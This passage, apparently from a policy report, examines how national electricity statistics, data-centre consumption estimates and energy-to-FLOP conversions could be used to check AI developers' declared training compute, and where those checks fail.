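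The definitions differ as well. The IEA's annual data and the United Nations' *Electricity Profiles* start from gross generation. The IEA's *Monthly Electricity Statistics* (2025) use net production instead, so even two IEA publications will not match for the same country. For 2025, the step from the EIA's main figure to gross generation looks roughly like this:

| US generation, 2025 | TWh |
|---|---|
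| EIA's net generation, plants of at least 1 MW | 4,425 |
| Small solar installations, EIA estimate | 93 |
| Electricity that power plants use themselves | up to about 220 |
| **Estimated gross generation** | **up to about 4,740** |

The third line, which applies Raimi and Newell's 5 per cent to the first, is probably too high given the country's dams, wind farms and solar parks. Even so, the IEA's and UN's figures for the same year could be as much as 7 per cent above the EIA's without any agency having made a mistake. The 220 TWh alone would run about 250 data centres of 100 MW for a year.

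Several smaller boundaries also differ:

- **Territory.** The IEA has included Puerto Rico in US generation since its data for 2017. This adds less than 1 per cent.
- **Small solar.** The IEA has made its own estimate of US solar power from sites that generate for themselves. It multiplies their capacity by an assumed average output of 12 per cent of the maximum.
- **Storage.** A battery reduces the EIA's total, because it takes in more electricity than it gives back, as the EIA's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States* explains. The IEA began to report US batteries' output as production in its 2025 edition, which raises its gross figure.
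- **Trade.** The US and Canadian figures for the electricity that crosses their border have not matched since 2016. Those of the US and Mexico have not matched since 2013.

The gap between generation and sales is larger because sales leave out line losses and direct use. Estimated gross generation for 2025 and that year's sales of 4,080 TWh differ by up to 16 per cent, though both figures can be correct.

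The IEA's US data come from the EIA, but the IEA's breakdown by sector is less reliable than the EIA's own sales data. The breakdown comes from a model based on the Annual Energy Outlook, the EIA's long-term forecast, and the model can be wrong. In 2016, steel production in electric furnaces rose by 6 per cent, while the reported electricity use of the iron and steel sector fell by 17 per cent. The utilities' reported sales are therefore a better source for a verifier measuring growth in US commercial electricity use.

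### Gaps within one table

Agencies' definitions do not explain everything. The United Nations' *Electricity supply and consumption*, a table in its yearbook, gives each country's supply, its final consumption, and the electricity that went to losses and the energy industry's own use. The UN warns that the figures may not add up exactly. For India in 2023 they are far apart:

- supply: 1,951 TWh
- losses and the energy industry's own use: 438 TWh
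- final consumption: 1,182 TWh

In India's 2023 figures, 331 TWh, or 17 per cent of supply, has no recorded use. In 2022, recorded use exceeded supply by 15 TWh. India's consumption is unlikely to have fallen by a sixth in a year when its supply grew by more than 7 per cent. The 2023 consumption figure is also within 0.005 TWh of the 2020 figure, so someone may have carried over an old value by mistake. India accounts for most of the 379 TWh gap in the world total.

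China's figures, by contrast, balance unusually closely. They match to the gigawatt-hour in 2020, 2021 and 2022, and differ by only 0.04 TWh in 2023, out of a supply of 9,439 TWh. DESNZ would suspect an adjustment, but statisticians may simply have calculated consumption by subtracting losses and own use from supply. In that case, comparing consumption with supply would not test the accuracy of either figure, because consumption was not measured separately.

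The choice of accounting year can also change a total. The IEA notes that some countries report by fiscal year instead of calendar year. India's fiscal year runs from April to March. In the UN's figures, India's generation grew by 141 TWh between 2022 and 2023. At that rate, the total for a fiscal year starting in April would be about 35 TWh higher than the total for the calendar year starting three months earlier.

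The agencies also draw borders differently. The UN lists Hong Kong separately from China, with a supply of 49 TWh in 2023, whereas the IEA outlook that Newell and colleagues examined counted it as part of China. The UN table has no row for Taiwan, which manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, but it has a row called "Other Asia" with a supply of 282 TWh. Dividing that supply by the row's figure per person gives a population of about 23 million, which matches Taiwan's.

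### Which inconsistencies would affect a compute check

If developers declare electricity in kilowatt-hours and identify the meter, differences over units, calorific values and traditional biomass don't matter. If a rule requires them to declare only "energy", the choice between electricity and primary energy does matter. Under the IEA's conventions, a developer that trained a model on nuclear power could report three times as much energy as one that did the same training on wind power. That threefold difference is larger than the factor of 2 by which two honest estimates of training compute can differ.

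The difference between gross and net generation matters little if the verifier uses only one series. If power plants always use about 5 per cent of their output, both measures grow at the same rate. But a verifier who subtracts the EIA's sales from the IEA's gross generation, and treats the result as unexplained consumption, will include hundreds of TWh that have an ordinary explanation.

Changes in classification are more troublesome, because they can look like changes in electricity use. According to the IEA, Spain introduced a new reporting system in 2024 that moved many plants between main activity producers, which generate power for sale, and autoproducers, which generate it for themselves. A verifier who watches autoproducers for signs of on-site generation at data centres could mistake this reclassification for new construction. Slovenia put electricity that it could not assign to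 any sector under commercial and public services until 2022, then moved it to another category, so part of any drop in reported commercial use at that point comes from the move. The IEA documents such breaks for each country, and a verifier would have to read these notes before drawing conclusions from a sudden change.

The fuel conventions matter again when a data centre generates its own power. For countries outside the OECD, the IEA does not always receive data on companies that do this (autoproducers). When the data are missing, it counts the fuel they burned as consumption by their sector, so a gas-fired plant at a data centre would appear as gas use and not as electricity. The verifier would have to work out the electricity from the gas.

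Suppose a 100 MW data centre runs all year on gas turbines that convert 40 per cent of the fuel's net heat content into electricity. It uses 876 GWh of electricity and burns gas with a net heat content of 2,190 GWh. If the supplier reports gross heat content instead, the figure will be about 2,430 GWh. A verifier who applies the 40 per cent to that figure will infer 973 GWh of electricity, 11 per cent too much. This error is small compared with the uncertainty in the compute estimate, and the verifier can remove it by asking whether the supplier reported gross or net heat content.

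## Do national statistics show how much electricity data centres use?

Most countries' statistics do not show how much electricity data centres use. The electricity that data centres buy is included in the national total, usually under commercial and public services, but is not reported separately. The widely quoted figures for the United States and the world come from models that multiply an estimated number of computers by an assumed power draw. Ireland publishes a figure based on meter records, and Great Britain published one in June 2026, but both leave out the electricity that data centres generate themselves.

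### Data centres in the official tables

DESNZ's *Update to estimates of industrial consumption within ECUK* describes the industry codes behind the UK's energy balance. These codes sort businesses by what they make or sell, so they fit data centres badly, because a bank or a car maker may run one without selling computing to anyone.

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has no separate industry code for data centres. The closest is 63110, for data processing and hosting. The ONS assigns codes to reporting units, the parts of a company that answer its surveys, according to each unit's main activity. If a property company owns several data centres, their activity appears under real estate. The ONS gave this explanation for its investment figures, but energy statistics that rely on the same codes have the same problem. The UK's new classification won't solve it, since codes will still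 depend on the unit's main activity. The ONS does not plan to use the new classification in the national accounts before 2031.

Data centre electricity can be counted under industry for a similar reason. If a car maker runs a server hall on its factory site and one meter serves both, the supplier counts all the electricity as the factory's. In the UK's tables, data centres belong under "Post and telecommunications", which is part of the commercial sector (Shah, 2026, *Data centre electricity consumption in Great Britain, 2020*, an article for DESNZ).

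Utilities' tariff classes don't isolate data centres either, because utilities design them for billing. In Ireland, a customer's tariff group depends on the type of use, the maximum power it may draw and the network it connects to, so data centres are spread over several groups. The largest data centres are mostly in the Large Energy Users category, which used 10,812 GWh in 2025, a third of the country's metered electricity. All Irish data centres used 7,663 GWh, so at least 3,149 GWh of the category's total went to other customers.

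American utilities report data centres as commercial customers. The EIA's *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026) estimates that servers alone used 7 per cent of the commercial sector's electricity in 2025, or about 105 TWh. This figure comes from the model behind the EIA's long-term outlook, not from the utilities' returns. In an earlier pilot study, the EIA approached 50 data centres and received nine responses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). The EIA has since proposed a new survey, and the EU has a database of returns from individual data centres. For the US total, the Congressional Research Service relies on a model from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre.

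### Counting computers instead of kilowatt-hours

Without official statistics, researchers have produced widely different figures. Kamiya and Coroamă (2025), in *Data Centre Energy Use*, reviewed more than 100 publications and found estimates and projections of under 200 to 1,200 TWh for 2020, and projections of just over 200 to nearly 8,000 TWh for 2030. The studies they rated lowest all extrapolated from proxies such as internet traffic. The studies they rated highest estimated global use in 2023 at 210 to 440 TWh.

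They then tested that range in two other ways. Adding up estimates from regional and national studies gave 290 to 470 TWh. Adding up the electricity use of 60 of the largest operators, with an allowance for the rest of the market, gave 300 to 380 TWh, which they adopted as their own estimate. The company data come closest to measurement, but the operators published them, so a verifier using them to check an operator would be relying on that operator's own figures.

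Berkeley Lab's reports are the usual source for the United States. The latest, by Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, is the 2025 update of a report from December 2024. Its method has four steps:

1. **Count the servers.** Take last year's number, add the servers shipped this year and subtract those that have reached the end of their assumed life. For AI servers this is five years.
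2. **Estimate the average power of each type.** A working server draws more than an idle one, so the model weights the two levels by the assumed share of time at each.
3. **Convert power into energy.** Multiply the number of servers by their average power and by the 8,760 hours in a year, then add storage and networking equipment.
4. **Add cooling and other overheads.** Multiply by power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment.

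Consider an AI server that draws 8 kilowatts when working and 2 when idle. Berkeley Lab assumes that servers used for training work 80 per cent of the time, which gives an average of 6.8 kilowatts. For inference it assumes only 20 per cent by 2030, because operators need enough servers for the busiest hours, and the average falls to 3.2 kilowatts. With the laboratory's PUE of 1.145 for AI facilities in 2024, the server accounts for 68 megawatt-hours a year in training but only 32 in inference. (Berkeley Lab calls these percentages utilisation, but they are closer to the share of time a server is busy than to the share of its maximum arithmetic rate that it achieves.)

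The model puts US data centres at 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7 per cent of the country's electricity. The projections for 2030 vary with the assumptions:

| Assumptions for 2030 | TWh | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 649 | 11.8% |
| 15% fewer AI chips | 578 | 10.5% |
| 15% more custom AI chips | 664 | 12.1% |
| AI chips last four years instead of five | 590 | 10.7% |
| Inference servers work more and draw more when idle | 782 | 14.2% |
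| All the low assumptions together | 521 | 9.5% |
| All the high assumptions together | 843 | 15.3% |

Assumptions about what the servers are doing change the estimate most, and they also have the weakest evidence. Smith and colleagues relied on conversations with industry experts, who disagreed. Some thought an idle AI server could draw 50 per cent of its rated power, while a hardware architect at a chip manufacturer confirmed the 20 per cent used in the reference case. The split between training and inference is also an assumption. Using information from the market research firm Omdia, Berkeley Lab attributes about 35 per cent of AI servers' power in 2024 to training, falling to about 20 per cent in 2030.

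The shipment figures come mainly from IDC, another market research firm. Its analysts combine reports from server makers, data on chip and memory production, and sales revenue divided by an estimated average price. They often revise the results. Recent forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 are as much as 50% lower than earlier ones, partly because each chip is becoming larger and more powerful. IDC also assigns every custom AI chip in the world to the United States, although Google, for example, rents out its custom chips in the Netherlands, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Smith and colleagues had no data to correct this.

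Estimates for past years also change when the shipment data are revised. Berkeley Lab first estimated that US data centres used 176 TWh in 2023. Its update gives growth of 14 per cent from 2023 to 2024, which implies about 168 TWh for 2023. The estimate fell because IDC had lowered its count of chips shipped in 2023 and 2024 and the laboratory had changed its assumptions about inference, not because of new meter readings.

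Government models also give different results. Berkeley Lab's 2025 figure, which is partly a projection, works out at about 234 TWh. The IEA says servers use an average of 60 per cent of the electricity in modern data centres. At that share, servers would have used about 140 TWh, a third more than the EIA's 105 TWh.

### The IEA and BloombergNEF

The IEA's global estimate relies on the same kind of evidence. *Energy demand from AI* puts data centres' consumption at about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. The IEA called projected server shipments the key input to its model and acknowledged "substantial uncertainty" even about present consumption. Its scenarios for 2035 in that publication range from about 700 to more than 1,700 TWh. The 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, gives 485 TWh for 2025 and projects 950 TWh for 2030.

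For the United States, the IEA's growth figures imply about 185 TWh in 2024, close to Berkeley Lab's estimate of 192 TWh. This agreement is weak confirmation because both estimates depend on data from IDC, which the IEA's *Data centre modelling approach presentation* (2025) names as the source for both the stock of equipment and how it operates. If IDC missed a large number of servers, both estimates would be too low. Their projections also diverge quickly when their shipment forecasts differ. Smith and colleagues describe the IEA's method as broadly consistent with their own, yet the IEA's 2025 projection for the United States in 2030 was about 430 TWh, a third below theirs.

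BloombergNEF, an energy research company, forecasts power capacity rather than annual consumption. Its main forecast starts from announced building projects and estimates how many will be completed. *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) forecasts US data centre capacity of 118 GW in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035. The 2030 figure is 52 per cent higher than the company forecast seven months earlier.

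A second scenario starts from expected sales of AI chips and assumes that nothing else, such as a shortage of grid connections, limits construction. The chips would need up to 325 GW of data centre capacity worldwide between 2023 and 2033, including 207 GW in the United States. This is 63 GW more than the project-based forecast for 2033, even though the chip scenario leaves out non-AI computing. Utility Dive (2026) reported a gap of 42 GW for 2030. BloombergNEF suggests that companies may replace chips sooner, install more abroad or buy fewer than expected.

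Comparing a chip-based estimate with one based on buildings is a better test than comparing two chip-based models, because the evidence comes from different sources, but it is still a very loose test. The 63 GW gap is larger than total US data centre capacity at the end of 2025, which was just over 47 GW. BloombergNEF had also forecast that capacity, and the actual figure was 16 per cent higher than its forecast.

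Capacity is also hard to convert into consumption. BloombergNEF expects data centres to use around 12 per cent of US electricity in 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *BNEF nearly doubles its US data center power forecast to 194GW* (2026). Berkeley Lab estimates nearly the same share, but it calculates that data centres would need 148 GW of grid connections because it assumes they draw on average only half the power they are entitled to. BloombergNEF's estimate is based on 118 GW of capacity.

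### Why a chip-based estimate cannot check a declaration

A developer that calculates its training compute from hardware multiplies its number of chips by their speed, utilisation and running time. Berkeley Lab calculates electricity use by multiplying the number of chips by their power and running time. Since both calculations start from a count of chips, a chip missing from both counts will not cause a discrepancy between them.

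Suppose a developer buys 100,000 AI chips through a channel that IDC doesn't track. It puts them into 12,500 servers like the one in the example above, trains on them for a year and leaves them out of its declaration. The servers and their cooling use about 0.85 TWh. If the developer buys this electricity from a utility, recorded sales rise by 0.85 TWh, but the modelled total for data centres stays the same because the model doesn't include those servers. A verifier comparing the declaration with the modelled total would find no contradiction.

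The model also cannot detect a false account of what known chips did. If the developer declares the 12,500 servers but says they ran inference when they were training, the servers use more than twice as much electricity as the declared work would need. A meter would record the extra electricity, but Berkeley Lab's total would not change, because the laboratory sets the split between training and inference in advance.

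The shipment data are still useful. Much of the information comes from manufacturers, who have no part in the developer's declaration, so a verifier could compare the number of chips declared with the number sold. It should compare these numbers directly, because converting them into electricity first adds assumptions about idle power, working hours and cooling without adding any evidence.

Even that comparison is weak for companies that design their own chips, such as Google, Meta and Amazon. Custom chips made up 27 per cent of the AI chips shipped in 2024. The manufacturers usually report revenue from custom chips as one total for all customers, and the companies that install the chips rarely disclose how many they have. Some of these companies also train large models, so the best count of part of a developer's hardware may come from the developer itself.

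### Ireland's metered series

Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) bases its data centre figures on electricity meter readings. In July 2026 it reported that data centres had used 7,663 GWh in 2025, 10 per cent more than in 2024, while use by all other customers rose by 2 per cent. Data centres' share of metered electricity was 23 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2015. The CSO's quarterly figures for data centres rise from 291 GWh in the first quarter of 2015 to 1,991 GWh in the last quarter of 2025.

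The network company, ESB Networks, gives the CSO records for about 2.6 million meters under Ireland's Statistics Act. Nothing in the records marks a meter as belonging to a data centre, so the staff have to find them. As the CSO's *Background Notes* describe, they:

- check what business each Large Energy User is in
- search for the names and aliases of known data centres among meters above 0.5 GWh a year
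- look at customers above 0.5 GWh in certain business parks
- examine every meter above 1 GWh

The staff also consult the business register, other organisations' reports and the internet. Data centres have no agreed definition, so the staff look for high electricity consumption that neither a large workforce nor another activity, such as cement manufacture, can explain.

The size limits hardly matter for AI training. A meter that records 1 GWh a year supplies an average of only 114 kilowatts, about a thousandth of the demand of a 100 MW data centre. A new site may fall below the limits in its first months, and the CSO revises earlier years when it finds meters it had missed or included by mistake. These revisions have been small. The CSO's *Data Centres Metered Electricity Consumption 2024* (2025) gave quarterly figures for 2024 that added up to 6,969 GWh. A year later, the CSO's total for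 2024 was 6,973 GWh, a change of less than 0.1 per cent. By comparison, Berkeley Lab's figure for 2023 changed by more than 4 per cent.

The series has other weaknesses as a check on declarations. According to the CSO's quality report, *Data Centres Metered Electricity Consumption* (2025), meter readings may be actual or estimated, and the file the CSO receives does not distinguish them. Actual readings may come from a meter reader or from the customer, so the operator may have supplied some of the figures. The CSO compares its results with the national energy balance and the energy regulator's reports. This comparison would reveal a large mistake but probably not a modest false reading at one site.

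Confidentiality also limits how the Irish figure can be used. Irish law lets the CSO use the information it collects only for statistics, and forbids it to give another public body any details that could identify a business. An AI regulator could see that Irish data centres used 7,663 GWh but could not find out from the CSO how much any one of them used. The published total also does not separate AI from other computing. It puts an upper limit on the grid electricity available for training in Ireland, but a very loose one, because it includes all the web hosting, storage and inference in the same buildings.

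### Great Britain's three figures

DESNZ has begun a similar series. Shah started with a government list of data centres, added sites from operators' websites and industry directories, and matched the addresses to electricity meters by hand. The 242 sites with matched meters used 4.5 TWh in 2024, or 2 per cent of the grid electricity used in Great Britain. In Slough, a town west of London, data centres used 65 per cent of grid electricity. The series leaves out enterprise data centres, which companies run for their own internal needs. If that exclusion covers a developer's private training cluster, the series would omit the cluster even if all its electricity came from the grid.

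For 2023, official bodies have now published three different figures:

- **7.6 TWh** from the National Energy System Operator, which took the capacity of data centres and assumed how much of it they used
- **4.1 TWh** from Shah's matched meters
- **2.6 TWh** from an older DESNZ series for England and Wales only, where Shah's method also gives 4.1 TWh

The capacity-based figure is 85 per cent higher than the metered one. Data centres missing from Shah's list may explain some of the difference, but he expects most of them to be small. A wrong assumption about how heavily data centres use their capacity could explain much more.

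The gap between the two metered figures is more surprising, because both come from the same meter data. The older series matches meters to buildings automatically, which can miss a large campus with several entrances and addresses, or a site whose meter record carries a former operator's name. Missing a few such sites changes the national total considerably. Meter readings therefore give a reliable national total only if the list of sites is accurate. A verifier checking one known data centre would not have this problem.

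DESNZ classes the series as official statistics in development and plans to add data for 2025 in 2027. It merges regions with very few data centres to avoid disclosing an individual company's consumption, so the published figures are least detailed where a single site would be easiest to identify.

### Electricity generated at the data centre

Neither the Irish nor the British series includes electricity that data centres generate on site. Chip-based models include it in principle, because they count servers regardless of where the power comes from. Leaving it out matters most in the United States, where developers are building their own gas-fired plants instead of waiting for grid connections.

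BloombergNEF counts 124 GW of announced on-site gas capacity for US data centres, but could find a target date for only 56 per cent of it. It calculates that 48 GW must be built by 2035 to meet its main forecast, unless the grid can exceed its record of connecting 10 GW of new data centres in a year. The IEA expects only 15 to 27 GW of such gas capacity worldwide by 2030, mostly in the United States. Satellite images showed that about a fifth of the American projects had begun clearing land or building.

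The IEA calculates that a data centre needs 30 to 70 per cent more on-site generating capacity than its demand to keep its supply reliable, so a generator's capacity overstates the computing it powers. On that basis, 15 to 27 GW of capacity would serve roughly 9 to 21 GW of demand and supply at most about 80 to 180 TWh a year. By comparison, all the plants that the EIA classes as commercial generated 15.3 TWh in 2025.

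Which US statistics would record this power depends on the ownership of the turbines and their connection to the grid:

| Arrangement | Utility sales (Form EIA-861) | Power plant data (Forms EIA-860 and EIA-923) |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre owns the turbines and is connected to the grid | Only the electricity it buys | Yes, normally in the commercial sector |
| Power company owns the turbines, which are connected to the grid | Yes, if the company reports the sale | Yes, in the electric power sector |
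| Data centre owns the turbines and has no grid connection | No | No |

In the last case, the main evidence is the fuel. Companies that deliver natural gas report deliveries to the EIA by type of customer, so gas burned at an isolated data centre should appear in the gas statistics even though its electricity appears nowhere. However, it would be counted in a sector total that includes the gas other businesses burn for heating, which varies with the weather. The gas supplier's record for the individual site would be far more informative.

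British statisticians have more data sources. The UK government's *Energy balance methodology note* lists a quarterly collection from autoproducers (businesses that generate electricity mainly for themselves) and surveys of gas suppliers. According to the government's notes, the older series for buildings in England and Wales excludes electricity generated on site. *Data Centres and the Carbon Budgets* (Daly, 2024) describes a shift among Irish data centres to on-site gas generation. If this shift continues, their published share of metered electricity could level off while their computing keeps growing.

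A data centre that draws a steady 1 GW from its own turbines uses 8.8 TWh a year, more than the metered consumption of all Ireland's data centres in 2025. If it has no grid connection, none of this electricity appears in utility sales. If it later connects to the grid and switches the turbines off, sales rise by 8.8 TWh a year even if it adds no chips. A verifier who treats growth in sales as growth in computing would miss the site when it opens and later mistake its move to the grid for a new site.

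## How much electricity does a training run use, and would it show in a national total?

A frontier training run today uses roughly 0.2 to 1.2 TWh of electricity at typical utilisation, depending mainly on the chips and the type of arithmetic. American suppliers sold 4,080 TWh in 2025, so a single run would be at most 0.03% of the national total. It would be a much larger share in a country the size of Ireland. In either case, a verifier would have to convert electricity into computing operations, and this conversion is much less certain than the electricity data.

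### From joules to operations

The conversion has four factors:

operations = facility energy ÷ PUE × share used for training × peak operations per joule × utilisation

Facility energy is all the electricity the data centre used, in joules (one kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules). The other factors have these meanings and ranges:

| Factor | Meaning | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| PUE | The site's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment | 1.1 to 1.2 at large AI data centres, 1.3 to 2.1 in improvised ones |
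| Share used for training | The part of the equipment's energy that went into the declared run | Close to 100% for a dedicated cluster, otherwise unknown |
| Peak operations per joule | The chips' maximum rate divided by the power that their servers draw | 1.0 to 1.9 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic, twice that in 8-bit |
| Utilisation | The share of the maximum rate that the run achieves | 20% to 60% |

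PUE is the best known of the four. Berkeley Lab assumes 1.145 for AI facilities. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing resources behind AI, assumes 1.2 for Colossus, the Memphis data centre where xAI trained its model Grok 4. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports that computing equipment can account for up to 90 per cent of a site's load, which corresponds to a PUE of 1.11. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) gives a higher range, assuming that cooling adds 30 to 110 per cent, and uses 60 per cent in its calculations. It mainly concerns small groups of chips hidden in ordinary buildings, where cooling is less efficient.

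To calculate peak operations per joule, the verifier needs the power use of the whole server. NVIDIA rates its H100 chip at 700 watts, but it rates a server with eight of them at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 kilowatts per chip, because the server also powers processors, memory and fans. Training uses less than the full rating. Latif and colleagues (cited by Vercellino and colleagues) measured a peak of 8.4 kilowatts on such a server. Parshall reports that the heaviest measured jobs averaged at most 76 per cent of the rating, and he assumes 80 per cent, which gives 1.02 kilowatts per chip. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so at that power its peak is about 0.97 trillion operations per joule. Using the chip's 700-watt rating instead would overstate the result by 46 per cent.

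It is easy to make the same mistake with a whole site. Ostrovsky points out in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that less than half of the power in an AI data centre reaches the chips. PUE does not capture all of the rest, because it counts a server's fans and processors as computing equipment.

Utilisation is low because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for the results of earlier calculations. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20 to 60 per cent, which makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of three even if the verifier knows everything else. The software that Vercellino and colleagues used to read the chips' power has an error of only about 5 per cent.

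The share used for training has no typical value, and Berkeley Lab's assumption of 35 per cent for the whole country can't be applied to one building. The verifier needs an account of what all the other chips were doing. Erben and colleagues note that when several processes share a chip, its utilisation log cannot separate them, so a developer might have to keep declared training on separate hardware. Scher and Thiergart describe a procedure called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of its chips' activities, the verifier checks it (for instance by re-running some of the work), and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for an undeclared run.

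### Which operations count

Two parties can agree on every kilowatt-hour and still disagree about the operations, because they count different things.

**Number format.** Chips can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and each halving typically doubles the operations per second on the same hardware. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all operations equally, whatever their format, because models trained with the same number of operations differ only marginally in capability. A developer that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic therefore needs about half as much electricity for the same declared compute. Some runs mix formats. If the verifier cannot tell which one the chips used at a given time, Erben and colleagues advise assuming the smallest, which may overstate the operation count.

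Manufacturers' data sheets add another factor of two. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that rate applies only with sparsity, in which half the parameters are zero and the chip skips them. Parshall uses the rate without sparsity, which is half as high. Erben and colleagues would also count only operations on nonzero parameters.

More radical number formats could make today's conversion factors useless. Erben and colleagues calculate that arithmetic that takes 7.66 picojoules in 16-bit form takes 0.20 picojoules in BitNet, an experimental design with 1-bit parameters. This 38-fold difference covers only the arithmetic, not the rest of the server.

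Developers who calculate training compute from a model's design count about six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Two are for the forward pass, which produces an output, and four are for the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6 per cent less than a detailed calculation.

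The chips may execute more operations than that, because developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results during the forward pass and recomputing them for the backward pass. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, they execute eight operations per parameter instead of six, or a third more. If they run at 53 per cent of their maximum rate, utilisation is only 40 per cent when counting just the operations the model needs. A verifier who uses 53 per cent will calculate a third more compute than a developer who declared only those operations, though neither has made an arithmetic error.

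**Experiments and failed runs.** Erben and colleagues would count only the final training run, excluding abandoned versions and failed experiments, and Epoch AI uses "training compute" in the same sense. An electricity meter records the experiments and failed runs too. According to Ostrovsky, final runs account for less than 25 per cent of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. These are rough estimates, and for the Chinese companies Epoch AI had to match spending in one period with models released about three months later. If electricity use is roughly proportional to spending, even an honest developer uses at least three kilowatt-hours on other research and development for every one in the final run.

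Developers normally run experiments as part of their work, and Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, considers them essential before a long and expensive training run. Because these experiments also use electricity, a verifier can't treat a large surplus of electricity use as evidence of an undeclared model. Hardware failures during a run matter much less. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours reduced utilisation by only 1 per cent when Meta trained Llama 3.

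Developers also use existing models to write synthetic training data for new ones. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving this computation out, but they acknowledge that a recital of the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that should count.

**H100-equivalents** express the capacity of different chips as a number of H100s. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Parshall uses for his thresholds, defines the unit in 16-bit arithmetic. At this precision, a cluster of 16 H100-equivalents has a maximum rate of 15,824 trillion FLOP/s. But Parshall's example of a large training run counts 8-bit operations, which the same cluster could perform at twice that rate. H100-equivalents also measure only capacity, so a verifier needs the running time and utilisation to calculate the total number of operations.

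Energy statisticians have dealt with similar problems, such as the difference between gross and net generation, which resembles the difference between executed and needed operations. Gross and net generation differ by about 5 per cent, while executed and needed operations differ by a third in the example above. Statisticians also have the UN's IRES rules and fixed factors for converting between their units, but no fixed factor converts H100-hours into useful operations.

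Comparisons meant for the public can depend just as much on definitions. Ostrovsky writes that the final Grok 4 run used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. That figure includes all their energy, such as fuel for cars and heating. The same amount of energy would cover the annual electricity use of about 29,000 average American households.

Common rules for estimating compute are at an early stage. Erben and colleagues base theirs on guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and still list standardisation as an open problem. They propose that developers make two estimates for each run, one from the hardware and one from the model's design, and report the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower figure. If the estimates were 7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the reported figure would be 9.3 × 10²⁴, just below the EU threshold for extra legal duties.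 An ordinary average would be 1.05 × 10²⁵, just above it.

### A run of 10²⁷ operations

Parshall calculates what a developer would need to train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP in secret. About 19,800 H100s could do it in 740 days, using 8-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation. With cooling they would draw about 32 MW, or 0.57 TWh over the whole run. Applied to that amount of electricity, the formula gives:

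1. **Facility energy:** 0.57 TWh is 2.05 × 10¹⁵ joules.
2. **PUE:** dividing by 1.6 leaves 1.28 × 10¹⁵ joules for the computing equipment.
3. **Share used for training:** 100 per cent, because the chips do nothing else.
4. **Peak operations per joule:** multiplying by 1.94 trillion gives a maximum of 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations.
5. **Utilisation:** 40 per cent of this is 10²⁷.

The 740-day figure comes from an argument about how long a training run can be before it stops being worthwhile. Chips, training methods and budgets improve every year, so a developer that starts too early will finish after a rival that waited and used better equipment. Parshall expects slow improvement under the draft treaty's restrictions and puts the limit at about two years. At today's pace of improvement, the limit would be about four and a half months. Finishing in that time would take about 107,000 of the same chips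 and about 175 MW, but the run would still use 0.57 TWh.

The energy changes much more with the hardware and the number format. Every figure in the table is for 40 per cent utilisation. The power ratings come from Parshall, as does the assumption that servers draw 80 per cent of their rating. The calculation also assumes that the newer chips, too, double their speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

| Hardware for 10²⁷ operations | 8-bit (TWh) | 16-bit (TWh) |
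|---|---|---|
| H100, PUE of 1.6 | 0.57 | 1.15 |
| H100, PUE of 1.2 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| B200, air-cooled, PUE of 1.2 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| GB200, liquid-cooled, PUE of 1.2 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

The B200 and GB200 are from the NVIDIA generation after the H100. The highest figure is five times the lowest. If utilisation can also be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent, the range widens to 0.15–2.3 TWh, a factor of 15.

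A verifier has to work backwards from energy to operations. If it knows only that a data centre used 0.57 TWh on one training run, the total could be anywhere between 2.5 × 10²⁶ and 3.8 × 10²⁷ operations. That range would contradict a declaration of 9 × 10²⁵, just below the threshold in California, New York and Illinois, but not a declaration of 5 × 10²⁶ when the true figure was 10²⁷. Knowing the chips and the number format would remove most of the uncertainty that doesn't come from utilisation. A developer could also accept the energy figure and claim that most of the energy went into experiments or inference.

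### Runs at today's frontier

The most detailed published estimate for a real run concerns Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours and calculates the electricity as follows:

- 700 watts for each chip
- multiplied by 2.03 for servers, switches and other computing equipment
- multiplied by 1.2 for PUE
- multiplied by three quarters, because average power during training is about that share of the peak

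This gives about 1.28 kilowatts per chip and 310 GWh for the run. Epoch AI warns that its chip-hours figure comes largely from xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

Epoch AI puts the training compute of Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Together with the chip-hours, this implies a utilisation of 57 per cent if xAI used 16-bit arithmetic throughout, or 29 per cent if it used 8-bit. Both are within the normal range, so good estimates of the chips, hours and electricity wouldn't be enough for an outsider to tell which format xAI used.

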